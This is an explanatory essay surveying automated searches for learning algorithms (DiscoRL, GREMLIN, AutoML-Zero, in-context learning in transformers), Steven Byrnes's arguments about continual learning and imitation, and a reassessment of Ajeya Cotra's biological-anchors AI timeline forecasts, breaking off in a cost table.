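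A large population of agents shares one meta-network while each agent plays in its own environment. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a smaller follow-up study, reports that each agent in the original project lived for between 20 million and 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. It also reports that the larger of the project's two searches used 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores for 60 hours, equivalent to about 14 years on one core.

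The smaller search used 57 Atari games and produced a rule named Disco57. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. This score is an average that excludes the top and bottom quarters of the results, on the scale researchers normally use for Atari, where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1.

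The Atari score doesn't show how well the rule transfers to other tasks, because the search had trained on the same games. Oh and colleagues therefore used Disco57, unchanged, to train new agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then ran the larger search on all three collections to produce Disco103. They tested both rules on a survival game (Crafter), a dungeon game (NetHack) and a puzzle about pushing boxes (Sokoban), which neither search had used. Across these benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods.

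Performance improved as the team added more varied and complex environments, just as it had when Chalmers added tasks to his experiment. The rules also worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than any agent in the search. This is some evidence, though only from games, that a search need not settle on a learner that stops improving when engineers enlarge it. Some of the extra numbers predicted large rewards, and others predicted how undecided the agent would be about its next actions, although the team had not specified either as something to predict.

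*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) had already shown that this kind of transfer was possible. Oh et al. trained an earlier rule, Learned Policy Gradient, entirely on toy environments, and it reached what they call non-trivial performance on Atari. Goldie and colleagues couldn't apply their language model to this rule because no published algorithm had a form that could serve as a starting point. DiscoRL's meta-network starts from random weights, so it doesn't have that limitation.

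Its freedom is still limited in other ways. People designed the agents' networks, chose the meta-network's inputs and outputs, and had the agents approach their targets by gradient descent. They also chose games with a clear score. The AI researcher Joel Lehman considers the main advance to be the search space, which is wide enough to contain new kinds of rule but narrow and smooth enough for a search to make progress. In his view, a radically different conception of reinforcement learning lies outside this space, and including it would take new human insights. He doesn't think the result removes human guidance from the design of AI, and he notes that the researchers don't claim it does.

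Lehman also doubts that meta-gradients will lead to endless innovation, because they make a long series of small improvements to a single rule. Evolution and language models can explore several ideas at once, and he reports that most researchers currently favour language models. His objection seems right about very different algorithms, but small steps can still add up to large improvements if the space is smooth, and DiscoRL started from a rule from which agents learned nothing.

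### Games made from random networks

People also design the games that searches like DiscoRL use, and a broader learner would presumably need many more of them. Gaspard, an independent researcher, tested whether random neural networks could supply the games instead. In each game, the situation is a list of 32 numbers, and the agent has four possible actions. One random network determines how each action changes the numbers. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent picks the same action as a second random network, and the other half depends on a third network's score for the new situation. Gaspard kept a game only if a standard algorithm could learn to beat simple fixed patterns of action in it.

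Gaspard used sixteen of these games to train a meta-network like DiscoRL's, starting from random weights. The search took about 616 hours of graphics-processor time and about 225 million steps, roughly 150 times fewer steps than Disco57 needed to reach its best rule. The new rule, also called GREMLIN, then trained fresh agents on the original sixteen games, four new random games and six designed by people. It did better than the untrained meta-network on all 26.

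DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015 that learns to estimate future reward, did better than GREMLIN on all sixteen training games, three of the four new random games and all six human-designed games. The average scores on the human-designed games also include one for Disco103, which Oh and colleagues have released to the public.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
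| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Higher scores are better in every row. Individual scores varied a lot around the averages. In Space Invaders, three of the five GREMLIN agents came close to DQN's average, but the other two scored 19 and 34, worse than with the untrained rule.

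On the four new random games, GREMLIN closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, so it had done more than memorise its training games. Its weaker results on human-designed games may mean that the random games were too similar. They gave a reward at every step and always ended after 128 steps, so they provided little practice at working towards a distant goal. Gaspard also thinks the search may have been too short. The study included only one run, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

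The Disco103 column shows that the discovered rule lost to DQN on four of the six games. The agents were small, received the console's memory instead of images, and trained for only four million steps, so this was not a fair repeat of the *Nature* results. But it suggests that the advantage of a discovered rule can depend on using it in conditions like those in which the search found it.

### Learners with less built in

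DiscoRL and GREMLIN both still use gradient descent to change the agent's weights. Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), describes attempts to remove gradient descent as well. According to Kirsch, most meta-learning researchers want a learner that adapts very quickly to tasks similar to those it trained on, whereas he wants a general-purpose learning algorithm that people could reuse on very different problems, as they now reuse hand-designed ones. He describes learning as making an agent's rewards rise over time, and says the outer loop should make them rise faster.

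The thesis arranges methods by how much structure people put into the learner. MetaGenRL has a lot of this structure. It searches for the quantity that an agent should minimise and leaves the rest to backpropagation. It found general-purpose rules that performed well on several simulated robots. Kirsch regards the parts that the search couldn't alter as a limitation, and his next method, Variable Shared Meta-Learning (VSML), does without them. In VSML, the network consists of many small recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next. They share the same weights, which stay fixed while the system learns a new task. The activity passing between the small networks changes instead, and the way it develops is the learning algorithm.

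VSML can encode backpropagation in its network activity, so its search space includes the standard learning algorithm designed by people. The search can also find algorithms that learn new tasks without calculating gradients. Sharing weights helps these algorithms generalize because one small rule, repeated throughout the network, can store little information about particular tasks. A related method, SymLA, uses similar symmetries to help agents handle new sets of actions and observations.

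Kirsch also trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to learn new tasks from examples in their input, with almost no structure of this sort. Their generality has to come from the variety of the training data instead. People can therefore design less if they supply more tasks, but they still have to provide one or the other. People also still design the outer loop in all these methods. A later chapter explores systems that would modify their own improvement process as well.

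### Programs made from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), which predates DiscoRL, is the search with the fewest assumptions about the form of a learner. It didn't assume that the learner was a neural network or used gradients. Its candidates were programs built from 65 operations of the kind students learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

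Each program has three parts. Setup runs once, Predict runs on every example, and Learn runs after the program receives the correct answer. In this language, a version of the delta rule could look like this:

- Setup: rate = 0.01
- Predict: output = weights · input
- Learn: error = answer − output
- Learn: step = rate × error
- Learn: change = step × input
- Learn: weights = weights + change

There are about 75 billion ways to choose six operations in order from a list of 65, before deciding which memory locations each one uses. Most of the resulting programs do nothing useful. Real and colleagues report that good algorithms can be as rare as one in 10¹² even for a trivial task.

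The search was practical because it tested candidate programs on small, simplified problems. Each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The system also compared programs' predictions to recognise those that did the same thing, which avoided repeated tests and made the search four times faster. The experiments typically used 100 to 1,000 cores for five days. With 1,000 cores at top speed, that is about four trillion programs. With that many attempts, random guessing might find a few solutions to a trivial task but would be unlikely to solve anything harder.

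Real and colleagues used evolution instead. They started with a population of empty programs and repeatedly copied a good one with a random change, such as an extra instruction, while discarding the oldest. This works only if some incomplete programs are better than others. In the example above, a cruder program that just adds answer × input to the weights can get many yes-or-no questions right, and a later change could make it use the error instead of the answer.

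On tasks whose correct answers came from random neural networks, evolution discovered two-layer networks that learn by gradient descent. Those tasks favoured neural networks, so the researchers switched to a task in which programs had to tell apart two kinds of object in small photographs. The best evolved programs did better than a hand-designed two-layer network. They used techniques that people had also invented, such as averaging the weights over time and adjusting the size of the gradient. The improvement carried over to full-sized images and three other image datasets.

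In a further experiment, the researchers started evolution from an existing algorithm and varied the conditions. When data was scarce, programs evolved something similar to dropout, which randomly disrupts a network during training so that it doesn't merely memorise its examples. When training had to be fast, programs evolved to gradually reduce their learning rate.

This is the best computational evidence so far for the third premise. A search that began with only arithmetic reached gradient descent and several of its standard refinements, which suggests that searches tend to find these ideas, as people do. But the researchers decided that learning would consist of a prediction followed by a correction, and gave the programs vectors and matrices. Simple image classification is also far from general intelligence. A program would need many more than six instructions to learn what a person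 can, and the search would have to test each candidate for much longer than a fraction of a millisecond.

### How Byrnes's claim has aged

Most of this record is compatible with what Byrnes wrote in 2021. Chalmers's search and AutoML-Zero mainly rediscovered methods that people already had. GPT-3's ability to learn from text in its input also came from an automated process, but Byrnes deliberately set it aside. A commenter later pointed to a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that had arrived at temporal-difference learning. Byrnes replied that the researchers had made sure their search space contained it, and that the search had added one short formula to what he guessed were many thousands of lines of human code.

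DiscoRL is harder to explain in this way. People had not already invented its rule, and nobody wrote the rule down as a formula. It also reached state-of-the-art results, which Byrnes had said no exception had done. His description of the record has therefore been out of date since 2025.

Byrnes's broader prediction, that a search would not be the lead designer of AGI, has held up better. He argued that outer loops are too slow to supply much information about the design. This is true of evolution, which gets one score from each inner run, but less true of a meta-gradient, which shows how to adjust every weight in the learning rule. Even Learned Policy Gradient, DiscoRL's predecessor, had a network of about 200,000 weights.

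The search designed less than the number of weights suggests, because many of the weights may be redundant. When Goldie and colleagues trained a network with layers half as wide to imitate Learned Policy Gradient, it did slightly better on new games than the original, so the underlying rule may be fairly compact. Even so, it is hard to call the rule a human design with some automatic tuning, because people chose neither what the agent predicts nor how it learns from those predictions.

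DiscoRL seems to fall between Byrnes's two categories. People decided that there would be an agent, a policy, a set of targets and gradient descent, and the search determined what the targets should be. Byrnes was less dismissive of such work than his original statement suggests. In the same discussion, he wrote that AGI might be a few more outer-loop searches away, though he doubted it.

### What nobody has tested

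None of these searches has produced anything close to a human-level general learner. The discovered algorithms classify small patterns and pictures, control simulated robots or play games. Each new DiscoRL agent begins with random weights, so an agent learning NetHack can't use what another agent learned about Atari, whereas people use what they know about one subject to learn the next. An agent in the DiscoRL search could train for up to 200 million steps on a single game. Even if each step were one frame of video, that would be more than a month of continuous play, while most people understand an Atari game within minutes.

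People also supplied the rewards in nearly all of this work. GREMLIN's rewards came from random networks, but a person chose the formula for combining those rewards. Lehman points out that designing reliable rewards for complex real-world tasks is an unsolved problem that these searches don't address. The large searches also haven't looked for innate drives, such as curiosity, along with the learner.

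Whether large searches converge on the same learning rule remains almost untested. The obvious test is to run a large search several times, with different games and random weights, and compare the rules it finds. Chalmers's networks were small enough that he could run his search ten times, and four runs ended at or near the delta rule. Goldie and colleagues note that modern searches take so much computation that researchers usually run each one only once.

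## Whether language-model training already finds a learning algorithm

The largest automated searches in AI are the training runs of language models, which aren't meant to find learning algorithms. A program adjusts billions of weights, first to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text and later to earn more reward on set tasks. Yet the finished model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. If this counts as learning, training is an outer loop that has already found a learner nobody designed.

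*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses the term "in-context learning" for the inner loop, in which a trained model improves within one input while its weights stay fixed. Given the input "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 10 → 21, 8 →", a good model continues with 17, because the rule is to double the number and add one. The rule isn't written in the input, and different pairs would have led to a different answer. The model retains no trace of the rule in a new conversation that starts with "8 →" alone.

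GPT-3 typically received 10 to 100 examples of a task. Across 42 benchmarks, scores rose with model size even without examples, but they rose faster with them. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 could fit simple numerical relationships about as well as Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method. GPT-3 also did better on the last of a series of such tasks than on the first, apparently because the earlier tasks had shifted its initial predictions to suit that kind of task.

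### Gradient descent within one input

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues studied how a network with fixed weights can learn, using transformers small enough to understand in detail. Their simplest network had a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input. They left out one of its usual operations, which made the layer easier to analyse.

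Suppose the input contains two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and then asks about 3. An ordinary learning program could assume that the answer is w times the input, start with w = 0, and improve w by gradient descent. With a suitable step size, its first step gives

w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1

so it predicts 3. The attention layer can make the same prediction without ever storing w. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 and 6, and uses the results to weight the examples' answers:

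0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3

More layers can carry out more steps. Here w would go from 1 to 1.5 and then 1.75, and the prediction would go from 3 to 4.5 and then 5.25, approaching the correct answer of 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues first worked out by hand which weights would make a layer do this. They then trained a layer on random problems of the same kind, and it ended up with equivalent weights. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to rescale the problem between steps. Akyürek and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time with a more elaborate construction, though von Oswald and colleagues note that training may not find it.

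*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for one simplified layer and random linear problems, the weights with the lowest possible error carry out exactly one step of gradient descent. Any training method that reaches the minimum will therefore find the same algorithm, which makes this a small but exact example of an attractor. However, people chose the network and the problems, and they already knew the algorithm.

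The learner that training finds also depends on the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if training inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, a network can learn to correct for this and so learn faster from typical inputs. This correction would work less well for inputs that vary differently.

### Whether large models work this way

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some set of weights lets a transformer carry out gradient descent on some task from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The experiments with small networks support only the first claim, because those networks trained only on lists of examples and answers, whereas language models train mostly on ordinary writing.

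Shen and colleagues also looked at the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. To match von Oswald's construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in two kinds of matrix would have to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices weren't nearly that sparse. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out, only certain products of the matrices need to match. Two matrices full of non-zero numbers can have a product that is mostly zeros.

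Their other main objection concerns the order of the examples. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, its predictions changed. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) replies that gradient descent also depends on order if it uses the examples one at a time. However, the paper reports no indication that real models internally run the full training calculation for a smaller transformer, though this is possible in theory.

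Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that, for transformers of any size, adding text to the input has the same effect as slightly changing some of the weights. For example, suppose one layer multiplies its input by 2, and adding the text raises that input from 1 to 1.5, so the output rises from 2 to 3. Leaving the text out and changing the layer's weight from 2 to 3 would give the same output.

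The computer never makes this change to the weights, and the change needed is different for each position in the input. The equivalence also holds for a network with random weights, which hasn't learned anything. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen measure of error. The theorem therefore can't show that a model contains a useful learner. Language models clearly do learn from their inputs, but how large ones do it is unsettled. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their mechanism to explain only a limited part of this learning.

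### Christiano and Byrnes on GPT-3

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used GPT-3 to challenge Byrnes's claim that people, not searches, invent learning algorithms. Byrnes had said that he meant the kind of learning algorithm that could read a book and then understand its subject better. Christiano replied that GPT-3 could read a thousand-word article and then answer questions about it, so by that definition the trained model was a learning algorithm, and an automated search had found it. He suspected that Byrnes was counting only algorithms that people understand, in which case it was no surprise that people had designed them all. If the objection was that GPT-3 could handle only short texts, Christiano thought Byrnes should consider that models were becoming able to handle longer ones. That trend has continued, and several models now accept a million or more tokens (words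 or parts of words).

Byrnes agreed that GPT-3 might in a sense learn things in the earlier of its 96 layers and apply them in the later ones, but he didn't think it was the right kind of learner to be an AGI by itself. His main reason was that a model can't keep extending its knowledge without limit while its weights stay fixed. A medical student's brain changes permanently as she studies, so she can use what she learned in one course in the next. A model with fixed weights has to work out any new idea from its input each time it uses that idea.

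Byrnes also argued that training rewards a model more for already knowing the answer than for learning it. For example, a model with the capital of Mongolia stored in its weights can predict the name the first time it appears in an article, while a model that has to learn it from the article can't. One condition for an attractor is that the objective rewards learning more than storing answers, and the training objective often doesn't. But a model can't have stored the names of a new novel's characters or the meanings of the symbols in a new paper, so training must reward some learning from the input.

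Finally, Byrnes thought this route would require solving the core problem twice. The training program would have to learn well enough to build a rich understanding of the world, and a second learner that could do the same would then have to emerge inside the model. He thought it would be easier to keep using the first one. He added that if nobody had ever thought of searching through a tree of possible moves, a network not designed for it would struggle to invent the method and would run it very inefficiently. But Christiano expected a well-chosen network to need less than ten times the computation of a purpose-built program. This seems to be a real disagreement about engineering, and the small regression networks don't settle it because gradient descent suits attention layers unusually well.

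### The argument from imitation

In 2026 Byrnes made a related argument about continual learning, which is learning that goes on during use and lastingly changes what the system knows. His standard examples are programs that teach themselves to play games, and people. Both can start with almost no skill, build new ideas on earlier ones, and work out things that nobody has shown them. He argues that a network can't acquire this ability by imitating something that has it:

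1. DQN, the hand-designed algorithm that outscored GREMLIN, learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. A transformer trains on the record of those steps by predicting each next move.
2. Engineers freeze the transformer's weights and let it play in DQN's place.
3. DQN would have continued to change its weights and improve. To keep up, the transformer must reproduce the effects of millions of changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates from its input.
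4. An ideal imitator could do this by considering every possible program, since one of them is DQN itself, including its learning rule. Training a transformer considers only what a transformer with fixed weights can calculate, and settles on whatever comes closest.
5. In practice, the only way to find out what millions of updates lead to is to carry them out. A system that does so is running the learning algorithm, not imitating it.

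Byrnes accepts, based on von Oswald's work, that a transformer can imitate a few learning updates. He thinks future models might match what a sealed group of human geniuses could do in a minute, but not the new sciences the group would develop in a century. Similarly, a model could imitate a person before or after a month of studying mathematics without being able to imitate the learning itself in a way that would extend to an unknown field. He says he isn't concluding that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence.

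One commenter thought the argument was really about transformers. Each layer can carry out roughly one update, so a network with 100 layers can make only about 100 successive updates each time it processes its input, however long the input is. Imitation might work for a network that carries a large, changing memory from one step to the next. Byrnes agreed that a billion numbers in such a memory could in principle stand in for a billion weights, but strongly doubted that training would ever produce a network that used them that way.

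### Notes, longer inputs and retraining

The most direct reply in the comments is that a language model can spread its learning over more than one pass by writing down what it has worked out and reading its notes later, as it already does when it reasons in words before answering.

Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Each concept depends on others, such as eigenvectors on matrix multiplication, and the model would have to make sense of all the material again for every word it wrote. He thinks any notes it took would just be more textbook material. A human student's notes are useful to her because her brain has changed since she wrote them. They wouldn't help her much if she could send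 them back to herself before the course.

The commenter replied that the model could write explanations suited to it better than any existing textbook. Reinforcement learning could reward it for finding wording it can absorb quickly and for noticing when it hasn't understood something. Writing also removes the strict limit on successive steps, because each word can depend on all the calculation that produced the previous one. But a long calculation still has to be passed on as a few words, and neither side could say how much understanding those words can convey. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment.

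Storing facts outside the model doesn't fully answer his objection either. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of a thousand textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man would need years of study before he could use the entries. A language model starts with far more background knowledge than that man, so a database is much more useful to it, at least until a task requires concepts its training didn't cover.

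Another commenter suggested turning what a model learns from its input into new training data and then updating the weights, a method called distillation. Byrnes allows that such a system might work, but says its continual learning would come from the program that collects the data and runs gradient descent. This matters for the search argument because people write that program. He also doubts that models on their own could invent useful new concepts and train them into their weights, though he leaves the question open.

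### How well models learn on the job

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests whether agents built on current models learn from experience. It contains 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The models' weights stay fixed, but the software around them keeps notes and reusable procedures. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Across 17 systems, detailed feedback and a second attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

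These scores alone aren't enough to tell how much the agents learned. An agent that had a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment and couldn't learn from earlier ones would pass about 46% of the assignments and finish about 24% of the tasks, almost exactly the best system's scores. But if the later assignments are harder, an agent could learn something and still have a steady success rate.

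Written experience does seem useful. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that the records agents built up while working kept their value when other models used them, so a company can share one agent's experience with all the others. This also suggests that the benefit came largely from information any capable model could use, and less from a change in how a particular model thought. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out that agents of this kind have made their substantial gains on benchmarks within a single, unchanging domain, which is easier than learning one thing after another without forgetting what came before.

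Other projects do change the weights. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that collects an agent's experience during use and trains the model on it, reusing stored experience so that it needs less new data. The traditional obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what a network already knew. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a machine-learning researcher, cites findings that larger and more thoroughly trained models forget less, but *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the magazine Transformer, reports some evidence that larger language models may forget more. According to the essay, forgetting is less of a problem than achieving cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier, as when a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts quickly learns another. The essay describes cumulative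 learning as the weakest point of current models.

Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that changes its own weights during use when the input is surprising. Ordinary training acts as an outer loop that shapes what the memory stores and forgets, so the design comes partly from people and partly from a search. A successor called Hope has several sets of weights that change at different speeds. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models received material on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model largely forgot the first language when it moved on to the second, while a version with three speeds of memory nearly kept its original performance.

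This is the kind of lasting change that Byrnes says frozen models lack, but so far only on a small scale. The largest model built entirely on the Hope design had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He wants a system that gathers its own training data from new experiences and works out for itself what problem it faces. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would get a satisfying solution in 2026. The October results give little sign of one in the frozen models that companies now sell.

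### How much data people and models need

Hope's largest model trained on 100 billion tokens. A commenter under Byrnes's post estimated that a talkative person, such as a teacher, speaks about ten million tokens a year. At that rate, the training text equals 10,000 years of talk, whereas children learn to speak within a few years. The comparison is rough, because the model also learned facts that no child knows, and children learn from sight, touch and conversation as well as from words. The model may also have been given more data than it needed.

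Models look much more efficient when they learn from their input, where they may need only a handful of examples. But *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) warns that a problem that is new to the inner loop can already be familiar to the outer loop. A model that learns to solve a puzzle from three examples may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles. If so, the examples mainly indicate which of its existing skills to use. People also bring earlier learning to a new task, so a fair comparison would have to account for the previous experience of both.

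Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, propose measuring how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game, and how many hours of speech a machine needs to reach a child's level in a language. They say that current AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, and that human experts do the learning for them by collecting data, choosing training methods and deciding when to build a new version. Toddlers direct their own learning by choosing what to attend to and switching between watching others, experimenting, following instructions and imagining.

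Dupoux and colleagues argue that AI systems lack three abilities found across the animal kingdom: choosing their own training data, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing. They propose a design with one system that learns from observation, another that learns from action, and a controller that directs both. An evolutionary outer loop would set the controller and the starting state of the two learners. They agree with Byrnes that current training hasn't found a human-like learner, but they are more willing to let a search help find one. They expect fully autonomous learning across a wide range of subjects to be "probably decades away".

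The claim that a deployed model learns "essentially nothing" is accurate about its weights but too strong about its behaviour, since models do learn within an input. Dupoux and colleagues regard the methods that let models adapt during use as minor variations on a rigid system.

### What frozen models can do anyway

Models have become very capable without this kind of learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that the best ones score above 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions where experts with doctorates average about 70%. In 2025 an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that simply scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning.

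These achievements are only weak evidence that the models contain a human-like learner, because they could come from an enormous stock of knowledge. One public training collection contains about two billion lines of code, which would take a person a century to read, day and night. Byrnes thinks someone who had read that much could complete a typical eight-hour programming task by recombining what they already knew, without learning anything new.

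That makes the models poor evidence that searches converge on the human algorithm, but it also makes the human algorithm less necessary. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that a language model might learn a new field less efficiently than a mathematician and still contribute new insights to it. Frozen models could therefore do most intellectual work before anyone finds a human-like learner. They would fall short of AGI, as defined here, mainly in work that requires mastering something really new.

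### What would count as finding one

The linear algebra experiment would be a good test. If a model with fixed weights could study the textbooks, solve harder and harder problems that weren't in them, and learn later topics faster because it had mastered earlier ones, training would have produced the kind of learner Byrnes says it can't. Removing every trace of linear algebra from the training data would be difficult, since physics, statistics and computer graphics use it heavily. A newly invented branch of mathematics would avoid the problem, if it weren't just a familiar one under new names.

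Byrnes proposes a cheaper test for imitators. Researchers would train a transformer on the record of a game-playing program as it improved, but cut the record off while the program was still mediocre. The transformer would have learned how to learn, rather than only how to play the game, if it then improved well beyond anything in the record instead of stopping at the level where the record ended. One commenter thought a transformer in a published experiment had already passed this test, but later agreed that he had misread a graph. That transformer had probably trained on later and better games than the graph showed.

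Another commenter reported a small success with a network he trained to imitate a strategy for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the finished network continued to learn up to step 100. The strategy only has to track how often it has tried each machine and how much each has paid, which a network can easily hold in its activations. But learning a new science requires concepts that build on one another, and a convincing result would have to show a frozen model still improving after weeks of such study.

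## What the search would cost and what that implies for timelines

The searches described so far tested small networks on short games and simple pictures. A search for the human learning algorithm might have to let each candidate learn for as long as a child does. The argument's fourth premise is that somebody could afford such a search.

The best-known numbers come from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), though it wasn't about such searches. In it, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to predict the arrival of transformative AI, which roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer) it would take to train such a system, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for them.

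### The lifetime and evolution anchors

Nobody had trained a transformative system, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up. The evolution anchor, as the research organisation Epoch AI defines it, is all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons.

*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* goes through the first calculation. A brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra estimated that this much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. She then multiplied the 10²⁴ FLOP by about 1,000 to allow for computers being less efficient than brains, and discounted the lowest values, which moved the middle of her estimate to around 10²⁸ FLOP. She gave this anchor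 a weight of only 5%, partly because several companies could already have afforded such a system and none had built one.

Byrnes doesn't accept that reason, because a company can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He also argues that the factor of 1,000 counts the inefficiency of computers twice. He estimates that simulating a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would already take about 200 kilowatts, while a real brain uses 20 watts. He expects the true factor to be well below 1, since engineers who understood the algorithm wouldn't have to simulate neurons. For example, one line of code that computes a sine might replace thirty neurons that pass a wave of activity around a loop. This is plausible for some circuits, but nobody knows how much of the brain could be simplified this way.

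The evolution anchor has a median of about 10⁴¹ FLOP, equal to 10¹⁷ human lifetimes of brain computation. Nearly all of this computation took place in nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that Cotra could ignore every other animal. She gave the anchor a weight of 10%.

The lifetime anchor is the compute needed for one inner run of the search by somebody who already has the algorithm. The evolution anchor is the compute needed for an outer loop that starts with neurons and is guided only by survival. An engineered search would presumably need an amount in between, but the two anchors are 17 powers of ten apart. The search could even need more than the evolution anchor, because that anchor leaves out the bodies and surroundings that the animals learned in, and because evolution may have been lucky.

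Cotra put most of her weight, 65% according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, on estimates that scale up existing neural networks. She calculated these as

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the system made it better or worse. Cotra's medians run from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones. A year contains about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so lengthening the horizon from one second to a year or more is enough to explain the difference. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought it might have to be long, because a transformative system might need abilities that evolution had tuned over generations that each lasted several years.

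David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* that the draft gave weight to frameworks that contradict one another. They do, since 10⁴¹ FLOP can't be necessary if 10²⁸ is enough. Averaging them is a reasonable way to express doubt about which is right, but the average may be a number that none of them supports.

### How the 2020 forecast has held up

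Cotra's report estimated a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux".

Alexander reassessed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He concluded that Cotra was right about most things, including the importance of computation and the willingness of companies to pay for it, but that her date was probably about twenty years too late. The main error was that she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She expected their efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it grew by about 200%.

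Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She expected progress towards transformative AI to be somewhat slower. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where many of the easy gains remain, than on tasks researchers have already mastered.

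Forecasters combine computation and the efficiency of algorithms into a quantity called effective compute. Alexander uses figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 to check Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies it by about 600 and the second by about 140,000. With the corrected rates, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030. *Takeoff speeds update*, another re-run of the model, predicts full automation of the economy around the same year. The two results are only partly independent, because both use Epoch's measurements of progress.

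The choice of anchor mattered less than critics had feared. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a system the size of a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast, because the extreme anchors cancel out. But this doesn't confirm Cotra's estimates of what AGI requires, since nobody has built it yet. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a reader's objection to Cotra's estimate that machines were about 300 times worse than brains, which was based partly on comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The reader, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out that such comparisons would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they can't be used to measure how good learning algorithms were in 2020.

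### The price of starting again

A search has to do one inner run for each candidate algorithm. In 2025 a commenter replying to Byrnes estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000, so a lifetime of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $700,000. For comparison, Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4.

| Search | FLOP | Compared with training GPT-4 | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
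| One simulated lifetime | 10²⁴ | One twentieth | $0.7 million |
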